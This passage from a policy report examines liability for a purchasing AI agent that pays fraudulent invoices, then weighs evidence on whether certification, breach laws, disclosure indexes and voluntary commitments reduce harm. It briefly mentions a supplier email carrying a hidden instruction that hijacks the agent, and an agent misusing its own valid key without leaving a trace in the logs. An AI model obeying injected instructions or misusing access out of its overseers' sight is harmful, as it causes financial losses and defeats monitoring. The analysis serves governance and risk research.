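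| Deployer (the manufacturer) | It gave the agent too much authority or ignored an alert | The permissions, the release decision and any unanswered alerts | Dated reviews, working payment limits and prompt action |
| User | An employee told the agent to skip a check, or approved the payment despite a warning | The instruction, the approval record and the employee's training | A copy of the approval screen, if it hid the relevant facts |

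The employee will rarely pay in practice. Employers are generally liable for honest mistakes their staff make at work, so the user's share returns to the manufacturer unless the employee acted dishonestly.

The contract usually decides the manufacturer's dispute with the developer. In many countries, negligence law offers little help to a business with a purely financial loss, especially when it could have protected itself by contract. A promise that the agent is "secure" is too vague to enforce. It is much better for the developer to promise that the agent will never request payment to an account outside the supplier register, since one logged request can prove a breach. If the manufacturer has no contract with the tool supplier, it may need the developer to accept responsibility for the tools the developer chose.

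Suppose the agent paid 30 false invoices before anyone noticed, causing a loss of $147,000. An arbitrator blames the developer for 40%, the tool supplier for 20% and the manufacturer for 40%. The developer would owe $58,800, but its contract caps its liability at one year's fees ($24,000). The manufacturer must absorb the other $34,800, which raises its own share to $93,600. The cap cuts the developer's share of the loss from 40% to about 16%, which weakens its financial incentive to prevent another incident.

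Developers have a fair argument for liability caps. If 1,000 customers suffered the same loss from one flaw, the developer would owe $58.8 million without a cap and might go bankrupt before paying most of them. The manufacturer also sets the agent's spending limit, and might set it carelessly if someone else covered every loss. However, the developer can fix a flaw once for all 1,000 customers, who can't repair the model themselves and perhaps can't even see the fault.

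A sensible way to divide liability is to make each party bear the losses that it could have prevented more cheaply than the others. The developer would be liable if the agent requested payment to an unregistered account, the tool supplier if its tool falsely confirmed a delivery, and the manufacturer if it raised a payment limit or ignored an alert. The contract could set a higher liability cap for losses caused by a flaw that the developer knew about and concealed.

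Liability is harder to divide when an outsider is involved. If a fraudster poses as Harlow Steel and diverts a payment that the manufacturer owed for delivered steel, Harlow still expects its money. Courts have faced this problem without AI. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer sent about $736,000 to a fraudster who had broken into the seller's email. A US appeals court sent the case back to determine whose carelessness had contributed to the loss. In Harlow's case, the manufacturer would want Harlow's email logs as evidence of a break-in, while Harlow would want the agent's logs as evidence that nobody phoned to check the new account.

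Each side therefore depends on records that the other holds and may have reason to withhold. A court can order a company to hand over its logs, but not logs that it deleted in the ordinary course of business. If the manufacturer has two years to bring a claim but the tool supplier deletes its records after 90 days, the claim will be hard to prove for most of that period. The contract should require every party to keep its records for as long as the others can make a claim.

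## Evidence on whether governance reduces harm

The best evidence that owners, audits and incident reports prevent harm would be fewer or smaller incidents at organisations that use them than at comparable organisations that don't, after adjusting for how many actions their agents take. Policies and certificates alone don't show that harm has fallen. The manufacturer could write a policy for its purchasing agent and still lose as much to fraud as before.

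Nobody seems to have published a comparison that tests whether governance reduces harm from AI agents. Companies rarely publish the data it would require, and most of the rules written for agents are less than a year old. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where certification schemes and reporting laws have existed long enough to study.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK certification scheme that began in 2014 and is now run by the NCSC and the technology ministry, DSIT. A certified organisation must have five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, the organisation assesses itself and its board signs off the answers. At the higher level, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. Certificates last a year.

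Certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same cyber insurance policy, according to 2022 data cited in DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024). Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials* puts the reduction at 92%, a figure from the insurer that provides the free policy included with certification. Reductions this large would justify a lot of paperwork, but these comparisons don't establish that certification caused them.

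Some of the difference probably comes from selection, because careful companies are more likely to get certified. Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of a claim each year and careless ones a 5% chance, with or without a certificate. If 90% of certified companies and 20% of uncertified ones are careful, their claim rates are 1.4% and 4.2%. Certified companies then make two-thirds fewer claims, even though certification prevented none. Selection could therefore explain much of the 80% gap, but for it to explain all of the gap with these numbers, every certified company would have to be careful and every uncertified one careless.

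DSIT's evaluation doesn't settle whether certification reduces harm, because it did not measure how many attacks succeeded. It also acknowledges that certified organisations may have cared more about security to begin with. In its survey, 82% of users were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, but organisations that had never held a certificate were similarly confident about their own security. However, 35% of users first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Caution played less part in their decision, so it would be fairer to compare their insurance claims with those of similar contractors that faced no such requirement.

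The result probably applies to agents best when the threat is an ordinary break-in. A company that installs updates and limits user accounts makes it harder for a criminal to steal the purchasing agent's keys. But a supplier's email with a hidden instruction could get past all five controls, because it contains no malware and arrives in a mailbox that must accept outside mail. DSIT also warns that the scheme does not address advanced, targeted attacks. The result is therefore no reason to expect a similar certificate to cut prompt injection by 80%.

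### Breach-notification laws and identity theft

Laws can provide better evidence than voluntary certificates because companies can't choose whether to take part. Between 2003 and 2018, every US state adopted a law requiring organisations to tell people about breaches of their personal data. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the different adoption dates to estimate the laws' effect from 2002 to 2009, and found that they reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

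Romanosky and colleagues compared changes in identity theft between states. Suppose reports rise from 100 to 104 per 100,000 people in a state that adopts a law, and from 80 to 90 in a state that doesn't. The first state still has more theft, but its rate rose by 4 instead of 10, so the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 6 reports per 100,000 people. They made this comparison across all the states in six-month periods, and adjusted for population, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

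The estimate could be misleading if states had adopted the laws in response to high identity theft, but Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more theft did not adopt them sooner. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's law, attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and the quirks of a departing senator. Causes like these make the estimate more credible because they are unrelated to the amount of identity theft.

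Other estimates vary widely. An early version of the same study, with data up to 2007, put the reduction at only 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effects of individual requirements by comparing each state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar earlier trends. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied the laws' effect on breaches themselves.

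| Requirement | Outcome | Change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach-notification law | Identity theft caused by breaches | −6.1% | Romanosky and colleagues |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | Identity theft reports | About −3% to −5% | Kesari |
| Duty to notify state regulators | Identity theft reports | About −10% | Kesari |
| Duty to disclose even low-risk breaches | Identity theft reports | About +5% | Kesari |
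| Any breach-notification law | Number and size of breaches | No decrease | Greenwood and Vaaler |

These results are partly compatible. If people who receive a notice freeze their credit, identity theft can fall even though criminals steal as much data as before. But Greenwood and Vaaler also found no fall in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term, which is hard to reconcile with the other two studies. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled". A basic duty to notify probably has at most a small effect.

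Kesari's results are the most useful for writing rules about agents, because they suggest that it matters who receives a report and what triggers it. A regulator can investigate a breach, which a customer often can't do. Notices about low-risk breaches may teach people to ignore notices about serious ones, although they might also prompt more victims to report a theft.

Incident reporting laws may work less well for agents because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and an agent that misuses its own valid key may leave nothing unusual in the logs.

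### Why having a control is not enough

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies that linked security measures to real incidents. The most effective measures were reducing the number of ways into a system and installing updates quickly. Results were less consistent for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. It reduced break-ins to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%. In a study of whole companies, however, it was associated with the smallest drop in insurance claims of the 11 controls tested, possibly because companies applied it inconsistently.

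The review concludes that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and that requiring specific controls is therefore unlikely to reduce risk. This conflicts with the optimistic view that Cyber Essentials, which requires specific controls, reduces risk. Neither position has strong support, because few of the 18 studies were designed to identify causes and none was a randomised trial.

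Simple comparisons between companies with and without a security control can be misleading. In one, companies with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware attacks, compared with 81% for companies without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't restore locked files, so the most likely explanation is that companies with better security in general also had better recovery plans.

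Eleven of the studies came from industry. A security vendor is unlikely to publish evidence that its own product fails, and a survey that a vendor pays for may measure only whether customers feel safer. Such evidence is more believable when it goes against the funder's interests. These findings give vendors little to sell, because the most effective steps were mostly ones that a company's own staff can take by following public advice.

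### What developers publish about their agents

Without incident data, outsiders can at least check which precautions developers disclose. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, looking for 45 pieces of information about each, eight of them about safety. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and 23 had no public information about third-party testing. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

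The gaps were largest for agents that automate business work, the kind a manufacturer would be most likely to buy. For these agents, 66% of safety entries had no public information, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Their vendors mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance with general standards. Across all 30 agents, the researchers found at least one such standard for 25 but internal safety results for only five.

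A missing entry in the Index doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests. The Index also can't show whether openness prevents harm. Eight of the agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, including Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety entries, and Manus, which had information in one. Well-documented agents may also attract more scrutiny, so a raw count of reported problems could make them look worse than they are.

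Policies for using AI responsibly are also spreading, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that progress is not keeping pace with deployment.

### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House first secured in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The average for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

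These scores measure public proof of compliance, which may differ from compliance itself. A company might guard its weights well but have good reason to keep the details secret. Even a high score doesn't show that a commitment changed the company's behavior, because the company might have taken the same steps without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them.

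A company can also change a commitment. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, explaining that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had acted slowly and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

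In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that they first reacted negatively to the update of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but came to view it more favourably. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones, and that the new policy keeps the safeguards already in place. The new policy also adds public risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals, but the goals are not binding and Anthropic largely judges its own progress. Williams and Freund still worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

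In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

Anthropic credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse, which were part of the safeguards it activated in May 2025. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own policy, but the safeguards do exist. Voluntary commitments seem to work best for precautions within a company's means, and worst when keeping them would put the company behind its competitors. They can also change quickly. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by 26 May, so customers that rely on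 it need to check which one applies.

### Objections and replies

One objection to governance is that compliance can take the place of actual security. Staff who are busy with forms have less time to remove an agent's old permissions, and a finance director might raise an agent's payment limit because of a certificate. The AI Agent Index supports this concern, as it found that vendors offer general certificates far more often than test results for the specific agent.

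Regulators and customers can test outcomes, such as whether the finance system holds a forbidden payment, instead of asking whether the manufacturer has a payment policy. A company can prepare for a test it expects, so auditors should vary their tests and run them unannounced.

Rules also lag behind the systems they cover, because officials may take years to agree on a control while agents and attacks change much faster. Anthropic had this problem even with its own rules, when laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

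A partial answer is to keep the duty fixed and update the details. Attackers never use about 95% of discovered software flaws, so the US government maintains a catalogue of those that criminals are known to exploit, which helps companies set priorities. Deployers could use a similar catalogue for agents to choose which attacks to retest, although its publishers would have to avoid giving criminals working examples. Some rules also stay useful for years. Anne W writes that Cyber Essentials has kept the same basic controls for ten years because even sophisticated attackers exploit basic weaknesses. Neither approach protects a company against an entirely new kind of attack.

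Compliance costs favour large companies. A $20,000 audit costs a company with annual revenue of $1 million 2% of that revenue, compared with 0.002% for a company with $1 billion. If customers demand the audit, a small supplier may lose contracts even if it is secure, leaving its larger rivals with less competition. Among UK private businesses, 30.8% of those with at least 250 staff held a Cyber Essentials certificate, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten. The Record reports that less than 1% of all eligible organisations are certified. Cost may not be the main reason for the low uptake, since users generally considered the scheme affordable.

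Some US states make duties proportionate by placing the heaviest ones on large developers. A deployer's size, however, is a poor guide to risk, because a five-person accounting firm can give an agent access to its clients' bank accounts. It would be better to base deployers' duties on what the agent can do, as a company's own risk rating does, and to require outside tests only for agents with dangerous permissions.

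Companies can withdraw voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Competition makes this worse because a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. An outside auditor can reveal a broken promise but can't prevent a company from changing its policy. A law that covers all competitors is better because it removes much of the disadvantage of being careful, and although legislatures can weaken it, they have to do so in public. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for such regulation.

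A customer can also write a promise into its contract, with a penalty if the developer withdraws it early.

### What a good study would measure

New requirements for audits and incident reports give researchers a chance to collect the missing evidence. They could record incidents before and after a requirement takes effect, both at companies it covers and at similar companies it doesn't, and compare the changes. The main outcomes should be serious incidents and money lost per 100,000 agent actions. Researchers should also record harm to outsiders and the cost of compliance, and define a serious incident before they see the results.

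A reporting law makes its own effect harder to measure because it changes how many incidents companies report. Suppose companies have 100 incidents a year and report 30% of them. If a new law reduces incidents to 75 and raises the share reported to 60%, reports rise from 30 to 45, a 50% increase, even though incidents have fallen by a quarter. Researchers therefore need some measures that don't depend on company reports, such as fraud losses confirmed by banks or the results of unannounced tests.

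The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* is a possible model for studying whether governance of AI agents reduces harm. It has tracked the security practices and incidents of medium and large businesses and high-income charities since 2021. The government acknowledges that organisations can report only the incidents they detect. Also, 44% of the organisations that agreed to take part in the fourth round did not. If organisations are more likely to leave after a serious attack, the survey will understate how common such attacks are.

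The study would also need to be large. Suppose 2% of companies have a serious agent incident each year and audits cut that to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 cover too few developers for this, but a rule for deployers could cover thousands. If a regulator could not audit them all in the first year, it could choose the first group at random. The companies still waiting would then be a fair comparison group, because more cautious companies would be no more likely than others to be audited first.
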